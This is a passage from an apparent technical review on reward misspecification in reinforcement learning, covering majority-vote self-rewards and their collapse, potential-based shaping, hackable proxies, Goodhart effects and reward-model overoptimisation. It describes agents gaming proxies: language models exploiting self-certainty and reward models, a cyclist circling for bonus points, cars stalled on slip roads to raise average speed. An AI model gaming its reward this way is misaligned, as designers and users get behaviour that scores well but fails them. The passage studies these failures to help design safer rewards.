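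At the start of training only 37 per cent of the majority labels were correct, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose the answer to a hard problem is 42. Of 64 attempts, six end in 17, two end in 42, and the other 56 end in assorted wrong answers, none of which appears more than five times. The label is 17, which is wrong. But the 56 assorted attempts receive 0, exactly as they would with the right label. Only the six 17s and the two 42s receive the wrong reward, so 87.5 per cent of the rewards are right. If the label is correct on 37 per cent of problems, and the other 63 per cent resemble this one, the overall share of right rewards is

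0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875 ≈ 0.92

The 92 per cent figure overstates how reliable the reward is for training, because the errors fall on the answers that affect training most. The average reward in the example is 6/64, or about 0.09. Relative to that average, each 17 counts as +0.91 and each 42 as −0.09, the same as any other unrewarded answer. Training on this problem therefore makes 17 more common and 42 rarer. The method's gains have to come from problems where the majority is already right.

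He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that all the rewards of this type they studied sharpen the model's starting preferences, which helps if the model is usually right when it is confident. Self-certainty is another example that needs no vote. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averaged over every step of the answer. A model that is sure of every token scores well whether or not the answer is correct.

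Taking more samples helps with only one source of error in majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates cases where a small sample happens to miss the model's most common answer from cases where that answer is wrong. A thousand attempts would fix the first kind of error, but in the second kind of case they would make the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer.

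### Collapse

He et al. found that training on rewards with no source outside the model often helps at first and then fails. On small sets of problems, it can avoid this failure even when the model's majority answer to every problem is wrong at the start. With a training set of normal size, training eventually collapsed with every reward of this kind, by about 1,000 steps in the most stable settings. Gupta and Joshi report one such collapse, with majority voting, in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

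The example with 42 shows why the average reward and the share of rewards that are right can move in opposite directions. Suppose that after more training, 60 of the 64 attempts end in 17 and the other four end in different wrong answers. The average reward rises from 0.09 to 0.94, but the share of rewards that are right falls from 87.5 per cent to about 6, because only the four attempts that don't match the wrong label are now scored correctly. A developer watching only the reward would think the training was going very well.

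A test average can hide the damage too. According to Gupta and Joshi, the three models that Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) trained in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window* together lost 21.6 per cent of problems and newly learned 0.7 per cent, yet the average score stayed flat or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it already got right most of the time, but stops giving the correct answer to problems it got right less than half the time.

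Self-certainty has had similar results as a reward. When researchers used a fixed model to compute the score, the model being trained learned to exploit the score by about step 100. When they updated the scoring model along with the trained model, training remained stable for all 150 steps of the experiment, but training on self-certainty collapsed in longer runs in other experiments.

### A little outside checking

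Small amounts of outside information change these results considerably. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were selected at random. Another method accepts the majority answer only if Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with true answers.

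The check can help even if it is often wrong, provided the training uses it to weight votes rather than to discard attempts. In one study, only 25 to 39 per cent of the attempts approved by a tool-based verifier were correct. Giving approved attempts extra weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Using the same verifier to discard attempts made results worse, presumably because a discarded correct answer can no longer win the vote. Other teams have tried to stabilise training without any outside signal. Their methods delay collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

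## When a proxy reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Suppose a designer has a sensible proxy and measures it perfectly, so that m = p and the only error left is p − r*. Even if p and r* differ at every step, they can have the same best policy. This happens only under strict conditions, which are known fairly exactly.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes the best policies, but adding a constant to every step can, as with the agent that did better by staying in its maze. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a general test for added rewards. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an environment.) Adding an extra reward F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever the original reward was, if and only if every policy earns the same expected return from F alone.

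If every policy earns the same total C from F, then adding F to the original reward changes every policy's value by C and leaves their ranking unchanged. To prove the converse, suppose F is harmless whatever the original reward. Then it is harmless when the original reward is zero everywhere. All policies are equally good under that reward, so they must all earn the same total from F.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the task never ends or if every episode has the same fixed length. It can change the best behaviour in the maze, because the agent's choices determine the number of steps.

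### Rewarding progress

Designers usually want to add hints to the reward, and these are more useful than constants. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) explains that an agent rewarded only at the goal may act at random for a very long time before it first gets there and has anything to learn from. Adding smaller rewards along the way is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm tried it in 1998 on a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

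Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to give hints without this risk. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a higher potential and loses by going back. Over a whole episode the discounted bonuses add up to

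[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. Because the agent doesn't choose its starting state, every policy gets the same total from F, and adding F leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

In tasks that end, the potential of a final state must be zero, as *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) points out. Otherwise the last potential stays in the sum, and the agent could gain by choosing where or when to stop.

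An example adapted from Klassen's (2016) lecture on the paper shows the difference between the two kinds of bonus. A cyclist rides from A to B to C, then either to the goal or back to A. The move to the goal earns 100 points, every other move loses one point, and there is no discounting. One designer adds a progress bonus of 3 points for each move from A to B or from B to C. Another uses potentials of 0 at A, 3 at B, 6 at C and 0 at the goal.

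| Ride | Intended reward | With progress bonus | With potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C back to A | −1 | −1 | −7 |
| C to the goal | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One full lap | −3 | 3 | −3 |
| A straight to the goal | 98 | 104 | 98 |

With the progress bonus, each lap earns 3 points, so a cyclist who keeps circling will eventually collect more than the goal is worth. The potential-based bonus adds the same points on the first two moves but subtracts 6 when the cyclist leaves C by either branch. Each lap therefore loses the cyclist 3 points, as it did without a bonus.

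Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other added reward may produce worse policies in some environment unless the designer knows more about the environment. Within their safe class they reported large savings in learning time, though the savings depend on the choice of Φ. Klassen suggests using an approximation of V*(s), the most the agent can expect to earn from state s onwards, as Φ. In the loop, V* is 98 at A, 99 at B and 100 at C. With these as potentials, every correct move scores 0 and turning back at C scores −3, so the agent gets immediate feedback on its mistake. A designer who knew V* exactly would already have solved the task.

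Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates the future reward from each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as a learner with no bonus whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). The bonus changes where learning starts but not which policy is best. A poor choice of Φ can make learning much slower, because if the estimates start too low, the time needed to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally, though learning was less sensitive to their scale than to the scale of ordinary reward terms.

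### Rewards that are equivalent in one environment

If the environment is fixed, reward can also be redistributed among the possible results of an action without changing how policies rank, as long as the average stays the same. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ only by such redistribution, positive scaling and potential-based shaping. Suppose that when the cleaning robot goes through a certain door, it finds a wet floor half the time and a dry floor the other half. A reward of 4 points in both cases has the same average as 8 points for dry and 0 for wet, so switching between them doesn't change the value of any policy.

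The equivalence disappears if the robot moves to a building where that floor is always wet, because one reward now gives 4 points and the other gives none. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that a reward that was equivalent in training can have any average value for every action whose results are distributed differently in the new environment. A designer who shows that a proxy is harmless in a simulator has therefore shown little about whether it is harmless in the real building, unless the proxy differs from r* only by scaling and potential-based shaping.

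### Unhackable proxies

Practical proxies usually leave something out, so they rarely rank all policies exactly as the intended reward does. They might still be safe if they only ignored some distinctions and never reversed one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated this possibility. Write J*(π) for the expected return of policy π under the intended reward, and Jₚ(π) for its return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ with

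Jₚ(π) < Jₚ(π′) and J*(π) > J*(π′)

If no such policies exist, the pair is *unhackable*, and an increase in proxy return can never bring a decrease in intended return.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives a point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. Cleaning one more room that the proxy counts gains the owner at least as much as skipping the kitchen loses. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more to the owner.

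The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random, because a policy can then lose a little on a room that the proxy counts and gain a lot on one that it does not count. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and a second cleans the attic 90 per cent of the time and the kitchen every time. The first scores 1 on the proxy and the second 0.9, but the owner values them at 1 and 1.9.

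The main theorem says that this always happens. If the available policies include every small variation on at least one policy, then an unhackable pair must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two must be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent pairs.)

A policy's visit counts are the discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action and state, so the value is linear in the counts. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The points with the same proxy value as a given policy form a flat surface through it, and so do the points with the same intended value. If the two surfaces differ, they cross at an angle, and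 policies in a wedge between them are better by the proxy but worse by the intended reward. When every small variation of a policy is available, some policy falls in that wedge. An unhackable pair of rewards must therefore have the same surfaces, which means they rank all policies in either the same order or opposite orders. Opposite orders are hackable, so the order must be the same.

Skalse and colleagues found that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, does not help, because both sets still contain all the small variations on some policy. For a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, every intended reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. One way to find this proxy is to change the intended reward gradually into its opposite.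 At some point a pair of policies must swap places in the ranking, and just before they swap they are tied. The reward at the first tie is the proxy, because it ranks equally two policies that the intended reward ranked differently, but does not reverse the order of any pair.

Such a proxy exists, but a designer may not choose it. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives 1 point for each is unhackable on deterministic policies. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score 2 points and the kitchen scores 1, although the owner would rather have the kitchen.

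Skalse and colleagues conclude from this that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if it is treated as a proxy for everything people care about. They advise developers to use learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, and to test that policy before deploying it.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds because a proxy counts as hackable if it misorders even one pair of policies, whether or not training ever comes near either of them. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the intended reward, though Skalse and colleagues admit that a robot learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is hackable once policies can be random, even though cleaning all three rooms is among its best policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition,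 under which hacking occurs only if optimising a proxy that correlates with the intended reward produces a policy that scores lower on the intended reward than the starting policy.

### Treating means as ends

The progress bonus failed because the cyclist could earn it repeatedly for reaching places that mattered only as steps towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slightly rewarding such steps as if they were goals can ruin a policy. The paper compares a state's reward with its value V*, which in its setting is how much more reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards than the best long-run average would give. The two can differ greatly. Few people enjoy sitting in a dentist's chair, for example, but it has high value to someone with toothache because it leads to treatment.

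A proxy p *conflates* reward and value if

c·p + k = (1 − β)r* + βV*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and at most 1. The degree of conflation, β, is the share of value in the mixture. The numbers c and k are there because scaling and shifting don't affect the ranking of policies by average reward.

The example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns 0 and can try to reach the instrumental goal, with a small probability ε of success on each attempt. At the instrumental goal, it loses a point per step. It can move from there to the terminal goal in one step, where it earns M points before returning to the common state. The agent can also choose to stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal.

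Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on spends about 98 per cent of its time in the common state and averages 0.97 points per step, the best possible result. The worst is to reach the instrumental goal and stay there, at −1 per step. With V* set to zero in the common state, a 5 per cent share of value gives this proxy:

| State | Intended reward | V* | Proxy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
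| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 |

Under the proxy, the agent does best by staying at the instrumental goal, where it collects 3.9 points on every step. The full circuit averages only 1.02 points per step because of the long wait in the common state, even though the terminal goal still earns over 25 times as much as the instrumental one. The best policy under the proxy is therefore the worst under the intended reward. With these numbers, a share of value slightly above 2 per cent is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the share, the same happens when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

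Using the same V* as a potential would have done no harm. The agent would gain 97.1 points on arriving at the instrumental goal, get nothing extra for staying there, and lose the points by the time it returned to the common state.

Conflation can come from bonuses that designers add by hand, or from learning a reward from human preferences. The usual method assumes that people compare two clips of behaviour by the reward earned within each clip. People also consider where a clip leaves the agent, and the method counts that as reward. Suppose people compare single steps from the same starting state and take full account of where each step leads. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the learned reward then equals V* plus a constant, so β = 1. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the agent then settles on the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

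Something similar happened in practice in 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed at the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It never moves on to the longer periods that would cure the patient and end the sessions.

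The paper doesn't claim that real learned rewards fit its formula exactly, and its theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. The result still shows what to look for. The danger arises when the agent can't often revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in states with high value and low reward.

### When a different reward gives better results

Rewarding the means to a goal can also help an agent learn. Marklund and colleagues note that biologists use this idea to explain why animals seem to have inborn desires for food and play, which contribute only indirectly to reproductive success. An animal that learned only from reproductive success would get very little feedback.

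Singh, Lewis and Barto turned this observation into a design problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. They separated the designer's objective, J*, from the reward that the agent receives. If πᵣ is the policy that a particular agent ends up with after training on reward r, the problem is to choose the r that maximises J*(πᵣ). The intended reward r* is one of the candidates, so the best choice is never worse than r*. Singh, Lewis and Barto, and later Sorg and colleagues, found that it can be better if the agent has limited foresight or limited time to learn.

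The cycling loop can illustrate this if we change it so that the cyclist can also stand still without penalty. The table compares the intended points earned by a cyclist who looks only one move ahead with those earned by one who plans indefinitely.

| Reward used | Looks one move ahead | Plans indefinitely |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reward | 0 (stands still at A) | 98 |
| Progress bonus | 98 | −3 per lap, without end |
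| Potential-based bonus | 98 | 98 |

Under the intended reward, the short-sighted cyclist sees only that the first move loses a point, and so never sets off. The progress bonus makes the first two moves attractive, and at C the cyclist can see the 100 points for the goal, and so finishes. The far-sighted cyclist would reach the goal without the bonus and goes wrong only because of it.

This result is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, which concerns unhackable proxies, meaning those that never reverse the order of any two policies, whoever is learning. A solution to the optimal reward problem only has to be right about the policy that one particular learner will reach. The progress bonus is hackable, but it is still a better reward than r* for the short-sighted cyclist.

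The potential-based bonus works for both cyclists because it changes the reward an agent sees one move ahead without changing the total for any complete ride. It is therefore the safer choice when a designer can find a suitable Φ. For the short-sighted cyclist, Φ must rise enough on each move to outweigh the penalty for that move. A suitable Φ may be hard to find if the designer doesn't know how to solve the task.

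A reward chosen to suit a limited agent can become harmful when the agent improves. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cyclist on the progress bonus gets 84.8 points for riding straight to the goal and 11.0 for circling forever, so the bonus is safe. With a discount factor of 0.995, the cyclist gets 103 points for riding to the goal and 201 for circling, so circling becomes the best behaviour. A designer who had tested the bonus only at 0.9 would need to replace it before training a cyclist at 0.995.

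## How optimisation separates the proxy from the outcome

A designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks the outcome in ordinary behaviour. Faster traffic generally means shorter journeys, and longer answers often contain more information. Training then searches for behaviour that scores unusually well, and the proxy may not track the outcome when behaviour is unusual. Goodhart's law is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975.

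The theorem on unhackable proxies implies that nearly every proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. How much the designer loses depends on the kind of error in the proxy and how far the optimisation goes.

### The best of a hundred

Suppose a program writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The answers' true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

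Without the error, the winner's true value would average 2.51. With it, the scores have a variance of 2 and spread √2 times as widely, so the winning score averages 3.55. Value and error contribute equally to that spread, so on average each makes up half of the winning score. The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal values and errors that average zero:

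expected true value = score × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

The highest-scoring answer has a true value of only half its score, but it is still far better than an answer picked at random, and choosing from more answers would improve it further. This kind of error reduces the benefit of optimising but never reverses it.

In this example, a reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it again the next time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't remove the error. Errors that vary each time an answer is scored, such as those of a checker that fails at random, affect training differently.

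The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. For example, suppose the error exceeds z with probability 1/z², for any z above 1. Then one error in 100 is above 10, and one in 10,000 is above 100. By contrast, a standard normal error exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 draws. The table gives the winner's average true value under each kind of error.

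| Answers to choose from | No error | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | about 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0.03 |

The heavy-tailed score is still useful for choosing among ten answers. Among 10,000, the largest error is typically around 100 while the best true value is below 4, so the highest-scoring answer is almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to that of a random answer.

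*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about scores that equal the true value plus an independent error. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, selecting for higher and higher scores eventually returns the expected true value to its level before selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the same selection raises the expected true value indefinitely.

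The effect of optimisation depends on whether the error is independent of the true value, as well as on the tail of the error distribution. Kwa and colleagues imagine a score that measures very good and very bad options exactly, but has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on options whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every true value, so the score looks unbiased. But the highest scores still go to middling options with large positive errors, so picking the top scorer from a larger set of options will not yield one with a true value much above 1.

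### Distortion and noise

In the best-of-100 example, the score measures the right thing imprecisely. Economists who study pay treat this as a separate fault from measuring the wrong thing, which even a precise score can do. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, distortion and risk. Distortion is the extent to which the measure points in a different direction from the employer's goal. Risk comes from noise in the measure, which makes an employee's pay depend partly on luck.

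An employer's measure of work can be distorted or noisy without being both. If the employer pays a cleaner for each gram of dust, weighed on a perfect scale, the measure is distorted but has no noise. Paying for clean floors, judged from a few rooms that an inspector picks at random, gives a noisy measure with little distortion.

Distortion roughly corresponds to the error p − r*, and noise to the measuring error, m − p. The match is inexact because some measuring errors depend on what the agent does. For example, if the camera misses dust under the sofa, the robot can raise its reward by moving dust there. This error acts like distortion, and averaging more pictures would not remove it.

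### Trading the outcome for the proxy

Distortion can make the true reward rise and then fall even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose a robot has 12 units of charge. Cleaning a floor uses 2 units and wiping a shelf uses 1. The owner cares only about floors, but the proxy gives one point for each floor cleaned and each shelf wiped.

A learner that starts idle can earn points by cleaning floors or wiping shelves, so it does more of both. It uses its full charge when it reaches four floors and four shelves, which gives a proxy score of 8 and leaves the owner with four clean floors. After that, it can score more only by wiping two shelves instead of cleaning a floor. Training ends with 12 shelves wiped, a score of 12 and no clean floors.

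Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same thing can happen in any finite environment. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, as in the proof about unhackable proxies. The points that the agent can reach form a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the solid raises both. When the learner reaches a face, as the robot does when its charge runs out, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, and this may lower the true reward.

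To see how often this happens, the team generated small grids, trees and random environments. They drew pairs of random rewards and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation became stronger. That share is a poor guide to how often it happens in practice, because designers don't choose their proxies at random.

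Proxies that point in nearly the right direction fail less often, but they can still fail. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, a 5 per cent share of value turned the best policy into the worst, although the two rewards in that example are only about 2.5 degrees apart. The agent can spend only a small share of its time at the terminal goal, so the points it can reach form a very flat triangle, and a slight turn in the reward's direction is enough to change which corner lies furthest along it.

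Karwowski and colleagues also give a rule for stopping in time. A designer who knows that the angle is at most θ should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the robot example, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1 point per unit of distance. The learner gains 1.41 points per unit before the charge runs out and 0.45 afterwards, so under the rule it stops at four clean floors.

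The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle θ might begin to fall. On average, this lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. The designer also needs a reliable limit on θ, which requires already knowing something about the true reward.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the outcome rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models as proxies on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

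They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)]

The sum is over all possible answers x. KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy more often gives answers that the original rarely gave. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Keeping the best of n answers gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for the best of 100.

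Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

- Keeping the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

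Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

The rule for independent normal errors predicts a steady rise, so it can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

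Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people, so their curves leave out the mistakes that human raters make. They also warned that the trends might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's choices in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement learning formula still fitted well. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

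Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL allowed, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The reasoning resembles that of the best-of-100 example. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so the policy can do no better than the best of those 2M. If the answers' true values are normally distributed, the value of the best of m answers grows only as the square root of log m. Keeping the KL divergence from the original policy small also limits improvement, because the policy then can't concentrate on the best answers.

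The experiments on the effect of data used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, and a linear fit only 57.1 per cent. The results therefore show that the peak score grows very slowly with M more clearly than they show that the growth follows a square root. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons can usefully allow about 2.3 more nats of drift. The formula describes the best gain that the data can support, and a method that keeps optimising the proxy beyond that point can still lose what it gained.

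### Why a limit on drift may not help

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, hoping to keep the model among answers that the reward model scores accurately. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

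Kwa and colleagues proved that a limit on KL gives no protection against heavy-tailed error. The error in the earlier table exceeds 1,000 in one answer per million. A policy that gives such answers 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points or more with a KL of 0.08 nats, though its answers are no better. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL could raise the average by at most 0.4.

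If errors are rarer and larger, a policy can make the same gain with an even smaller KL divergence. Errors above a million occur once in a trillion answers, and a policy that raises this rate to once in 100,000 also gains 10 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not produce them.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. The researchers scored random text and ordinary chatbot answers, then used an automated search for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that produced their highest-scoring input 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. More powerful search methods might find larger errors.

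Another theorem by Kwa and colleagues implies that relaxing the KL penalty should keep improving the answers if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall instead. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make an answer worse. They accept that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

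Capping the reward removes the heavy tail but can introduce a new fault. For example, a trading agent whose penalty for losses is capped would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both exceed the cap.

### Why a good fit to the data is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model on answers from the original language model, before reinforcement learning. A low average error on those answers does not guarantee a low error after reinforcement learning, because that training changes which answers the language model gives.

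Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except those that use one trick, which appears in one answer in 10,000 and earns 5 points too many. The average error is 0.0005 points, and a test on 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no examples of the trick. If training leads the model being trained to use the trick in every answer, the average error rises to 5 points, even though the reward model hasn't changed.

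The KL of this policy is only 9.2 nats, because KL grows with the logarithm of how much more often the policy gives an answer. Another measure of drift, the chi-squared divergence, grows in direct proportion:

χ² = Σ π(x)²/π₀(x) − 1

For the policy that always uses the trick, χ² is 9,999. *Correlated Proxies* uses this measure to limit the harm that a proxy can do. It requires only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation ρ above zero over the states and actions that the original policy visits. Write ΔJₚ and ΔJ* for the changes in average proxy and true reward after training, and σₚ and σ* for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the original policy. Then

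ΔJ*/σ* ≥ (1/ρ)[ΔJₚ/σₚ − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.6 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the same proxy gain does not guarantee any true improvement. The χ² has to compare how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there, because comparing only their choices within each state can miss large changes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made almost the same choices as the original, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

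The experiments included traffic control with average speed as the proxy, a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political downsides of decisions, and diabetes treatment whose proxy prioritised the cost of insulin. A larger reward model served as the true reward for a chatbot. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Task | Original policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on visits |
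|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In the traffic task, the unpenalised policy stopped its cars on the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. Average speed rose, but the drivers behind those cars never got onto the motorway. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the problem didn't show up under normal driving, where the proxy correlated well with the outcome. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the policy's choices and the states it visits are the same thing, so the two penalties in the last row differ only in how they measure drift.

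The table shows the best case for each penalty, using the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who could measure only the proxy could not have chosen the strength this way.

### Complete optimisation of a fixed reward

Stopping early and penalising drift both limit optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines what happens without a limit. In its model, a designer gives the agent a proxy that scores outcomes, regardless of the actions that led to them. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true reward of an outcome lies between −1 and 1.

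Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines. The first, V₀, is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best expected true reward from perfectly optimising a reward unrelated to the true one. A very capable robot doing this might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary score, so they expect V̄ to be near zero and far below V₀. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below V†, a safety threshold between the two baselines.

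Their main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain for the agent to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1/q) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best unrelated reward. D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b. For each outcome, the probability that a capable agent could bring it about is averaged over possible environments, and q is the highest of these averages.

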